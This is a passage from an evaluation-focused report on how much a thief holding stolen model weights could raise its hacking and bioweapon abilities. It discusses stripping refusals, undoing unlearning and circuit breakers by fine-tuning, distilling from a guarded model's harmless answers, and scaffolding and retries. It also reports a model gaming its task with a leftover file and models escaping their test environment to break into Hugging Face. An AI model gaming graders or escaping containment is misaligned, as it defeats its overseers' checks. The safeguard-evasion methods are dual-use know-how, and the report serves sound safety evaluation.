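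It also helps to know what the model couldn't do. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the simulated network attack until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the results whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. A thief might fix poor planning with a better scaffold, but would probably have to train the model to add a missing skill.

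### Making a model ignorant

Developers can filter a subject out of the training data or make a finished model unlearn it. They can also try tamper-resistant training, which aims to make refusals or unlearning hard to undo, typically by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights until the safeguard survives them. Some researchers also try to confine the model's knowledge of a subject to particular weights during training so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards.

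An ordinary test cannot reliably distinguish a model that never learned virology from one that has only stopped answering virology questions, because both may score no better than chance. To tell them apart, evaluators train each model on the subject and record how quickly its score rises. If the knowledge is absent, the model should need about as much data and compute as one never trained on the subject. If the score rises much faster than that, the knowledge was still in the weights. Evaluators should plot the score against the amount of training to show what a thief with a given budget would get.

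Safeguards added after the main training have mostly done badly on this test. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method that its developers said was the first to withstand the demanding attacks they considered. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that tried different attacks, by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025). These found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and noticeably damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. More generally, attackers could undo existing safeguards of this kind with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights.

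In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. It suppressed knowledge about biological threats very well at first, but the suppression quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on unrelated, harmless text. The model can't have learned about biological threats from text that didn't mention them, so the knowledge must have been in its weights all along.

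### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering the training data would last longer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Before training, they searched every document for terms from a list based on papers about dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

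O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. With four options, random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they matched the unfiltered model on other subjects.

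O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 24,000 documents on the forbidden subject. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

It is a good result for a defence, but the attack was tiny by the standards of a well-funded thief. It took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. Even at $4 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost less than $140. Using the rule from the previous section, the number of operations was about

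6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

The funded team's training budget is 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 40,000 times as much. A larger model would narrow the difference because it needs more compute per token. But training Kimi K3 on the same amount of text would still cost only about $400 in compute, if the team could get enough GPUs to hold the model.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that somebody who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, code and expertise for thousands more. They think a lack of good data is more likely to hold an attacker back. The documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including its test questions, and deliberately avoided really dangerous material. A thief would need real information about weapons, which is harder to find and takes an expert to check. Nobody seems to know how much of it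 would be enough.

### When the thief supplies the information

O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers to test how well filtered models use information supplied in the prompt. Filtering lowered the models' scores when they had to answer from memory. But when they could read the relevant abstract first, the filtered models did well, like the unfiltered one, because they could still read and reason about biology despite having lost the facts.

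Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use an abstract in the prompt, so the two defences partly covered each other's weaknesses. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and abstracts in the prompt together, and a thief who holds the weights can use both.

How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. If it turns up in an ordinary web search, the thief could have read it without the model, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model then adds little. That seems too reassuring if the thief cannot understand the papers, since the model could still explain them and apply them to the thief's own problem. The case for filtering is more convincing for knowledge that isn't written down in one place, such as the practical tricks that laboratories pass on in person, because the thief cannot paste it into a prompt. But a multiple-choice test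 is poorly suited to measuring whether the model had such knowledge before the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping this would be harder to undo than ignorance. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that seeing so much biology-style text helped the models guess, even though the facts were wrong.

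The models were small and weak, even for their size, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to hold conversations or use tools. A leading model might work out missing facts from related ones. Casper and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering.

### Why two larger models lost so little

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biological material and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. They removed the refusals from both models, which then scored about the same on biology, so halving the data had no visible effect.

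This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half as much biology text is still trained on a lot of it. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model can learn them even if some of those documents are missing. The comparison is also rough, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues still found the result encouraging, because if twice as much biology text made so little difference, a thief might not gain much quickly by training the model on the missing text.

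Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a more recent and more direct test of hacking ability. Moonshot found that the model got better at breaking into software during training. The company traced this to security material in the data used midway through training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both from the version it intended to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

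Moonshot then gave both versions tasks based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts per task to exploit the flaw well enough to run code of its choice. The version trained on everything succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the filtered version on 81%. Kimi K3, the previous model, had succeeded on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). More than four fifths of the improvement over K3 therefore remained when Moonshot filtered out the material it had blamed for that improvement.

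There are at least two plausible reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so any security knowledge in K3 presumably remained. Exploiting a flaw also draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when a developer can cut out a whole field of science or engineering. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attack and defence overlap so much.

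A thief could probably make up most of the 9.5 points just by trying more often. Suppose, for simplicity, that every attempt at every task has the same independent chance p of success. For the filtered model,

1 − (1 − p)<sup>3</sup> = 0.81, so p ≈ 0.43.

With that chance, a thief who tried each task five times would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three attempts. This calculation overstates the thief's success, because some tasks are much harder than others and a few may remain unsolved however often the thief tries. It still suggests that the safeguard does little more than make a determined attacker try a few more times.

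### How far each thief's ceiling falls

Evaluators should lower a thief's ceiling for a safeguard only if someone with at least that thief's resources has tested it. By this standard, refusal training does not justify lowering the ceiling for the funded team or the state programme, so evaluators should start from the helpful-only score for both. The small group might take a few weeks to remove refusals from a large model, or might fail. But they could also get a copy with the refusals already removed, so the helpful-only score is the safer assumption for them too.

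Filtering a whole subject out of the training data from the start could make a substantial difference to what the small group can do. Their five days on an eight-GPU server come to more than 900 GPU-hours, enough to repeat the *Deep Ignorance* attack about 27 times on a model the size of the one in that paper. But they would have trouble collecting the data, and a single server doesn't have enough memory for ordinary fine-tuning of a model as large as Kimi K3. They would mostly be limited to what they could find and put in the prompt. If the *Deep Ignorance* results carry over to larger models, which is uncertain, filtering could reduce the group's score on factual questions to around chance when they have no relevant text, but reduce it very little when they do.

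For the funded team, the same safeguard looks more like a delay. A $200,000 dataset would use up 4% of its $5 million, and its own scientists could write and check the examples, which might take several months of the team's year. The model might still end up worse than one that had learned the subject in its original training, but nobody has tested filtering against an attack of that size. Until someone does, evaluators have no good basis for subtracting anything from the team's ceiling in biology. For hacking, the Kimi result puts the reduction at no more than about 10 points with three attempts per task, and probably less for a team that can make more attempts.

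A state programme could replace the missing material from its own secret research, and it has enough compute to retrain the model on a whole field. It may not need to do either. For its comparison, Moonshot had to train a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that could solve 90.5% of the hacking tasks. If the company kept that version, a state that broke into its computers could steal it instead of the filtered one.

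## Training the model for the dangerous task

Removing refusals gives a thief whatever skill the model already has. The thief can then train the model on the harmful task itself, much as companies train general models to write software. OpenAI tried to measure what this adds to its own gpt-oss, and found a moderate gain in biology and hardly any in hacking. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, got much larger gains from further training another open-weight model, though it used far more computing power than OpenAI assumed an attacker would have. OpenAI's result therefore seems to reflect what one modest attack would gain rather than the most that further training could add.

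### Learning from examples and learning from practice

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked examples, such as complete records of somebody breaking into a test computer. As in ordinary training, the program corrects the model's prediction at every token. The method takes little computing, but somebody has to supply the examples, so it works best when a human expert or a stronger model can already do the task. Worked examples also tend to contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them may not recover well from its own.

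Reinforcement learning lets the model practise. The model attempts each task several times and a grader scores the attempts. In a common version of the method, the training program then works out

advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score for that task.

Reinforcement learning can compare a model's attempts with their average score, making the steps in above-average attempts more likely and the steps in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the model succeeds in two of eight attempts. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage (its score minus the average) of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. People therefore often train the model on worked examples first, then switch to reinforcement learning once it succeeds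 occasionally.

Training a model through practice takes so many attempts that grading each one has to be quick. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, to take control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user's account. Each test computer had a random secret in a file that only the administrator could read, so a program could confirm a takeover immediately. The best version of the model had practised on about 24,000 attempts. At ten minutes each, a human expert would have needed 4,000 hours to grade them, or about two years of full-time work.

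The researchers tested the model on 12 scenarios they had kept out of its training. It succeeded 40.8% of the time at first, 79.2% after supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions from a larger model, and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. The training cost about $121, little more than 1% of the small group's budget.

The gain was narrow, though. All the trained model's failures came on one scenario, which involved a type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training. The model succeeded in two of ten runs on that scenario, while Gemma 4 31B, which is nearly eight times larger and did not have this training, succeeded in all ten. Longer training also made the model worse on unfamiliar computers, although it still did well on those it had trained on. Evaluators who train until the money runs out could therefore underestimate a thief, because the thief would keep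 the best version.

Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run without any of this training. The experiment is therefore a good guide to how cheaply a small model can catch up on one task, but a weaker one to what a thief could do with a leading model when the goal is something leading models can't yet do.

Biology has fewer automatic checks, but researchers can score questions about DNA, RNA and proteins when they already know the answers. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved results on such questions, especially unfamiliar kinds, and that most of the improvement came early. But researchers can't use an answer key to check whether a new protocol would work in a laboratory.

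### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with models that people could already use, and how much an attacker could improve it. They worked on the larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its original training took 2.1 million H100-hours. An attacker who spent $1 million at $3 per H100-hour could add about 16% to that.

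After removing the refusals, Wallace and colleagues trained one version for biology and another for hacking, mainly by reinforcement learning.

The biology version practised with a web browser, because OpenAI had found in earlier work that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests. Its training questions came from several places:

- public collections on biology, chemistry and laboratory work;
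- private OpenAI datasets, including one on practical knowledge made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy;
- laboratory protocols in which o3 had planted errors;
- the browsing data that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web research product.

The hacking version of the model was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to defeat the security of a deliberately vulnerable program or puzzle to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. A program can grade the result by checking for the flag. The model could browse the web and run commands in a terminal with common security tools installed. Many solutions are online, so the researchers blocked the sites they found that hosted solutions and any page that contained the flag.

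The training challenges were at high-school or university level, or had no assigned level. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes several connected steps.

They compared gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model they had judged to be below the company's "High" risk threshold. In biology they also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They didn't retrain these three models, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to what an attacker could already do with an open model. This matters less for a ceiling, which depends on the trained model's own score.

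### Why biology improved and hacking didn't

With refusals down to nearly 0%, the biology version improved substantially on many of the tests. It still scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's internal biology tests except one on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, where it scored one point higher. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though it had been trained on that task. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

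The hacking version did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, though within the margin of error. In OpenAI's model card, it scored 3 points below o3. No model completed any of the cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a forerunner of o3, and had the model choose the best of several next steps. None of the extra methods added more than four points, but the researchers calculated that hundreds of retries per challenge could raise the score a lot.

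They attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding the browser, and say neither helped much with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests. The trained version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work with tools over many steps, so a little more practice didn't help much.

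Two experiments from the same month support this. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on just 486 successful solutions and raised their scores on capture-the-flag tests by up to 9.9 points. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reported gains of up to 11.4 points from training on solutions that a language model had made up from written accounts of old competitions. Open models like these had seen few examples of this work. The best CTF-Dojo model still solved only 31.9% of the challenges at the first attempt. Worked examples seem to help a model that has had little practice much more than one whose developer has already trained it extensively.

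If Wallace and colleagues are right, the biology result came mostly from removing obstacles, and less from training than it first appears. An evaluator with a good helpful-only model and a good browsing tool could probably have measured most of the gain without training the model on biology.

### The outside review

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and based its review on an early draft, a description of the training data and records of a trial on o4-mini. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days.

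METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of them, while METR's table adds up to 8. Some of the adopted changes made the attack stronger. METR had asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI responded by adding the protocols with planted errors. ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI also replaced an earlier version of the test that had overstated models' ability.

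OpenAI turned down some other suggestions. One was to have the model make several attempts in every evaluation and pick the best. OpenAI expected this to add little.

METR's complaint about thresholds remains unresolved. OpenAI had concluded that even the trained versions did not reach its "High" level, and METR asked what score would have counted as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, explain why it chose them or say how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the High threshold. They also have to trust that OpenAI set the threshold before it saw the results. The scores are therefore much more useful than OpenAI's conclusion for estimating a ceiling.

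The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model on a large scale and publishes the improved weights. OpenAI treated that as out of scope, but a state that stole a model could do the same kind of retraining in secret.

### How much harder a thief could try

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have brought out the model's full capability because their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple and they did no further pre-training.

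For hacking, the shortage of data looks fixable. Their 264 challenges covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. By the rough calculation given earlier, a million dollars could pay for practice on hundreds of thousands of tasks, so their attacker would run out of challenges long before running out of money. But more can be made quickly. Zhuo and colleagues built a program that turned archived challenges into working test environments in about half a second each, a job that could take an expert up to an hour. Of 658 environments, 650 passed their checks every time. Nothing comparable exists for laboratory work, where each new question with a trustworthy answer may take a scientist hours to produce.

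Further pre-training means continuing the original kind of training on a large body of text about one subject. Wallace and colleagues thought it might add knowledge that reinforcement learning alone does not, especially if an attacker put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. It may also make later reinforcement learning more effective. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of further pre-training on code, then identical reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting code, the more it achieved during reinforcement learning. An evaluator who skips further pre-training may therefore underestimate the benefit of reinforcement learning too.

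### Whether the 2025 result applies to later models

A thief's training arguably adds even less now. Developers have kept giving their own models more practice in programming and tool use, so a thief who repeats the same kind of practice would be adding to a larger amount that the model has already had.

Other evidence suggests that models could still improve considerably at hacking in 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI linked its recent gains in hacking partly to models working on their own for longer. This ability is close to what gpt-oss had lacked, which suggests that an attacker might gain more by teaching a model to persist and manage its time than by giving it more security puzzles. However, the two scores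 belong to different models, and a thief may not be able to match what OpenAI did in those three months.

Stronger models can also practise on harder tasks. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup> − p<sup>8</sup>.

At a success rate of 0.1%, a model learns something from fewer than one group of attempts in 100. At 5%, it learns from about a third of them. gpt-oss never completed a cyber range unaided, so OpenAI's attacker would have gained very little by training it on complete attacks. By July 2026, leading American models were getting through most of a simulated network attack on average, so they presumably finish it some of the time. A thief could therefore usefully train one of those models on complete attacks.

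Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a repeat of the experiment on a 2026 model. The security material raised the score by 9.5 points, which halved the failure rate from 19% to 9.5%. When a model is already good at a task, the change in its failure rate describes the gain better than the change in its score.

How much a given gain matters also depends on how capable the model already is. In 2025, a few extra points could not have made gpt-oss an expert hacker. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model might have "critical" hacking capabilities, the highest level on its scale, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). Someone who stole a model like that might not need to train it.

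### What Cursor got out of Kimi K2.5

Cursor built Composer 2, a model for long programming jobs, from the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor gave the model further pre-training, mostly on code, and then reinforcement learning on realistic software tasks in the same scaffold its customers use.

| Test (score in %) | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
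|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The gain of 25 points on CursorBench is far more than OpenAI's researchers got from gpt-oss in hacking, and Kimi K2.5 was already good at programming. Part of the gain arises because Cursor wrote CursorBench from its own engineers' work and trained the model for similar jobs. The measured gain also depends heavily on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Multilingual, training seems to have added 8.6 points if both models use Cursor's scaffold, but only 0.7 if Kimi's score is the one Moonshot reported. On Terminal-Bench, the smaller estimate is still about 11 points. To measure what training adds, evaluators should first make sure the untrained model has a scaffold that suits it.

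When Cursor trained a model with reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best score from several attempts both rose, so it seems to have become able to solve problems that retrying alone had not solved. This is evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do in one attempt out of many. If that view were right, the training would do little for a thief who can retry as often as they like.

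All this took a lot of computing. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), so Cursor must have used about three times as much as Moonshot had. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens, which is an assumption but a plausible one for a model of this kind, Cursor's share was about

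3 × 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

That is about 17 times the funded team's training budget and a sixth of the state programme's. The funded team could not repeat the whole project, but it might get a good part of the benefit. Each doubling of Cursor's further pre-training improved the model's prediction of code by roughly the same amount. If task scores improved the same way, a team with a seventeenth of the compute would miss only the last four doublings.

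Cursor later trained the same Kimi weights again, more extensively. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. For some of them, a model removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it so that the program passed its tests. handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's part of the total compute at 85%, which would be nearly six times what Moonshot used. The new model came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A thief can thus make the same stolen weights more capable by using more compute to train them.

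The extra practice also taught the model to cheat. In one task it found a leftover file and used it to recover part of the code it was supposed to work out itself. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools. An evaluator who relied on the automatic grader alone could mistake such tricks for skill and overestimate the most a thief could do with the model.

Cursor had advantages that a thief would have only in some fields. It knew what its customers asked for, and almost any software project can supply tasks with their own tests. A thief interested in hacking would be in a fairly similar position, but one interested in biological weapons would not. No company has published a comparable result for laboratory work.

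### Training on a safer model's harmless answers

A thief who is short of data could get some of it from other AI services, even well-guarded ones. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of harmless chemistry questions and used the answers to fine-tune open-weight models that no longer refused requests. They then tested those models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured the result as

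gap recovered = (trained model − original model) ÷ (strong model − original model),

where each term is a score and the strong model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. If the original model scores 1, the strong one 3 and the trained one 1.8, training has recovered 40% of the gap.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered about 39% of the gap, and the same model recovered 71% when trained on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus. More examples helped on some tasks, while on others the gains stopped after about 500. In a separate comparison, training on questions about making harmless organic compounds recovered 34%, while training on questions about inorganic chemistry recovered only 11%. The answers in both sets were similar in length and format, so the model must have learned some chemistry and not just a more polished style.

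The training itself was very cheap. The main dataset had 9.7 million tokens, so one pass through it with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. That is about three hours on one H100 at the utilisation assumed earlier, which costs less than $10. Real training would need more GPUs to hold the model and probably several passes. Training on about the same quantity of textbooks helped little or made the model worse.

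Safeguards still reduced the benefit. Llama recovered 51% of the gap when Kaunismaa and colleagues trained it on openly harmful examples, compared with 34% for harmless ones. Nobody tested the answers in a laboratory. Another language model graded them, and it agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons but lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. One wrong solvent can ruin a chemical procedure, so recovering 71% of a gap in scores doesn't mean recovering 71% of the ability to make anything.

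This method needs a teacher better than the student. The open models gained little or got worse when trained on their own answers, so somebody who has just stolen the strongest model available would probably benefit least. The method would be more useful to a thief whose model had fallen behind the public services or lacked a subject because the developer had filtered it out. A thief could also use a stolen model as the teacher. It would not refuse to write harmful examples, which could then be used to train a much smaller model that the small group could afford to run.

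### Guarding the trained copy

If evaluators do this work well, they end up with a copy of the model that complies with every request and is better at causing harm than the original. A thief who stole that copy would get the results of the training without having to do it. Wallace and colleagues kept their trained weights private and published only an outline of the procedure. Normann and colleagues released their model, data and code. That seems defensible for a skill that larger public models already have, but it would not be for an enhanced copy of a leading model.

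The improvements may take up much less space than the model. If evaluators train only a small set of added parameters, they can save those as a separate file. Even when Cursor adjusted all trillion parameters, the changes from a single training step compressed to a few gigabytes. If the original weights are public, as with gpt-oss, a thief needs only the file of changes. The training tasks, expert-written examples and automatic graders also need protection, because anyone who had them could repeat the training on a different model.

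Evaluators also have to keep a copy trained for hacking inside its test environment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from theirs. During its training runs, Cursor put each task in a separate virtual machine and passed all internet traffic through a service that could block it. Evaluators need at least that much isolation for a hacking model, and should probably cut off the internet altogether unless the test requires it.

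The trained copy should be at least as secure as the developer's best model, and as few people as possible should have access to it. Once the tests are finished, it is safest to delete the copy's weights and keep the scores. The evaluators would have to pay for the training again if a new question came up, but for an attack on the scale of OpenAI's, that expense is small compared with the harm that could follow if the copy were stolen.

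## Adding tools, scaffolds and inference compute

A thief can get more out of stolen weights without changing them. They can give the model tools, rewrite its instructions, allow it more turns, run it many times on the same task or have several copies share the work. Most of this is easier than training, and even the small group could do much of it with free software. For the strongest models of 2026, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less than the amount of computing used on each task, so an evaluator who stops attempts early will probably underestimate the most a thief could do.

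ReAct, one of the simplest scaffolds, is a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as a command to run on a computer, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result before the model chooses the next one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Triframe, which divides each step among several copies of the model. One copy advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

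A scaffold also manages the model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack soon produces more than that. Many scaffolds therefore have the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. Without this, an attempt ends when the text reaches the model's limit, even if the thief could afford to go on.

### What $36 of computing bought

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker with a tiny budget and no help from human experts or a stronger model could improve a hacking agent, meaning a model working inside a scaffold. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges.

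They took the challenges from three collections. InterCode CTF has 100 from a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 from New York University's annual competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions. They tried five ways of improving the agent:

- letting it start a challenge again from scratch, up to a set number of attempts;
- allowing more turns within each attempt;
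- having the model read the record of its last failure and add advice to its own instructions before trying again;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at practice challenges;
- having the model rewrite the part of the scaffold that controls how it plans and uses tools, and keeping the version that did best in practice.

Extra attempts, extra turns and rewritten instructions cost the attacker money during the attack and help only with the current target. Fine-tuning and redesigning the scaffold cost money before the attack, but the improved agent can then be useful against many targets. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but including it let the researchers compare all five methods at the same cost. To test the improvements made in advance, Wei and colleagues removed ten faulty InterCode challenges, used 54 for practice and kept the other 36 for the test.

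More attempts and more turns helped on all three collections, but with diminishing returns. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, which extra turns couldn't fix. Rewriting the instructions after each failure worked better than starting again. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful attempts improved results on new challenges, but training for twice as long made the model's solutions less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. The redesigned scaffolds did better than the original, although results varied considerably between versions.

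Wei and colleagues then gave the attacker eight H100-hours, worth less than $36, to spend on the 36 test challenges, or about a dollar per challenge. The budget allowed up to 33 attempts of 20 turns, 5 attempts of 50 turns, or 15 rounds of rewriting the instructions. Fine-tuning used most of the budget in advance and left enough for about three attempts.

Their headline result is that this budget can improve the agent's performance by more than 40%. The improvement is relative to a baseline of 0.58, meaning that the original agent solved 58% of the challenges in a single attempt. A 40% improvement on that is

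0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81,

or a gain of about 23 percentage points. The improved agent also had many attempts at each challenge where the baseline had one, so part of the gain comes simply from trying again. An evaluator shouldn't apply the same percentage to another model. One that already solves 80% of the challenges cannot improve by more than 25%.

The result is still useful because the attacker was so weak. The small group could spend nearly 300 times as much, and Wei and colleagues left out things a real attacker would probably use, such as a web browser and reinforcement learning.

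### How much repeated attempts can add

Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, an evaluator runs n attempts, counts the c successes and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose 3 of 12 attempts succeed. There are 66 ways to choose two of the 12, and 36 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 36 ÷ 66, or about 45%. The evaluator does this for each task and averages the results. The formula works only when k is no larger than n, so 12 attempts give no direct estimate for a thief who makes a thousand.

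The average success rate in a single attempt isn't enough to work out pass@k. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on every task in a test. After 12 attempts at each task, it will have solved

1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup> ≈ 72%

of them, and with enough attempts it will solve nearly all. Now suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its single-attempt average is still 10%, but 12 attempts solve only

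0.5 × (1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 47%,

and no number of attempts will take it past 50%. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate on each task as well as the average, since a thief with money for many attempts would get very different results in the two cases.

Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. A hacker usually can, but with other kinds of work a thief may end up with several plausible answers and no way to choose between them. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task. Using the answer key to choose the best run raised the average score by 4.5 points. Combining the runs by majority vote, without the key, raised it by only 0.5 points at three times the cost.

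McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, found a similar effect in medicine in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader scores against doctors' criteria. Dividing the same token budget among ten attempts instead of using it all on one raised average success from 50% to 78%. But the 78% counts the best of the ten answers, and only the grader's scores showed which one that was. Models also tended to reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

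For biological weapons, pass@k will probably overstate what a thief could do. The funded team's scientists could read a few dozen protocols and throw out the bad ones, but they couldn't test thousands in a laboratory. A fairer measure is the quality of the answer this team would choose, which evaluators could estimate by having scientists with similar training pick one of the model's answers without seeing the scores.

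### Copied programs and live networks

Repeated attempts work best on a problem that the attacker can reset. A thief looking for a flaw in a copied program can run it on their own computer, crash it and restart it in the same state as often as they like, without the program's owner finding out. The same is true of testing guesses against a stolen file of scrambled passwords.

An attempt on a live target can affect later attempts. Wei and colleagues give the examples of a login page that locks an account after several failures and a network that blocks the attacker's address. They allow only one attempt at such a target, so they use the single-attempt score rather than pass@k.

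One attempt may be too strict, since defenders miss things. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gives the defenders a chance q of noticing and shutting the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever gets in is

p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

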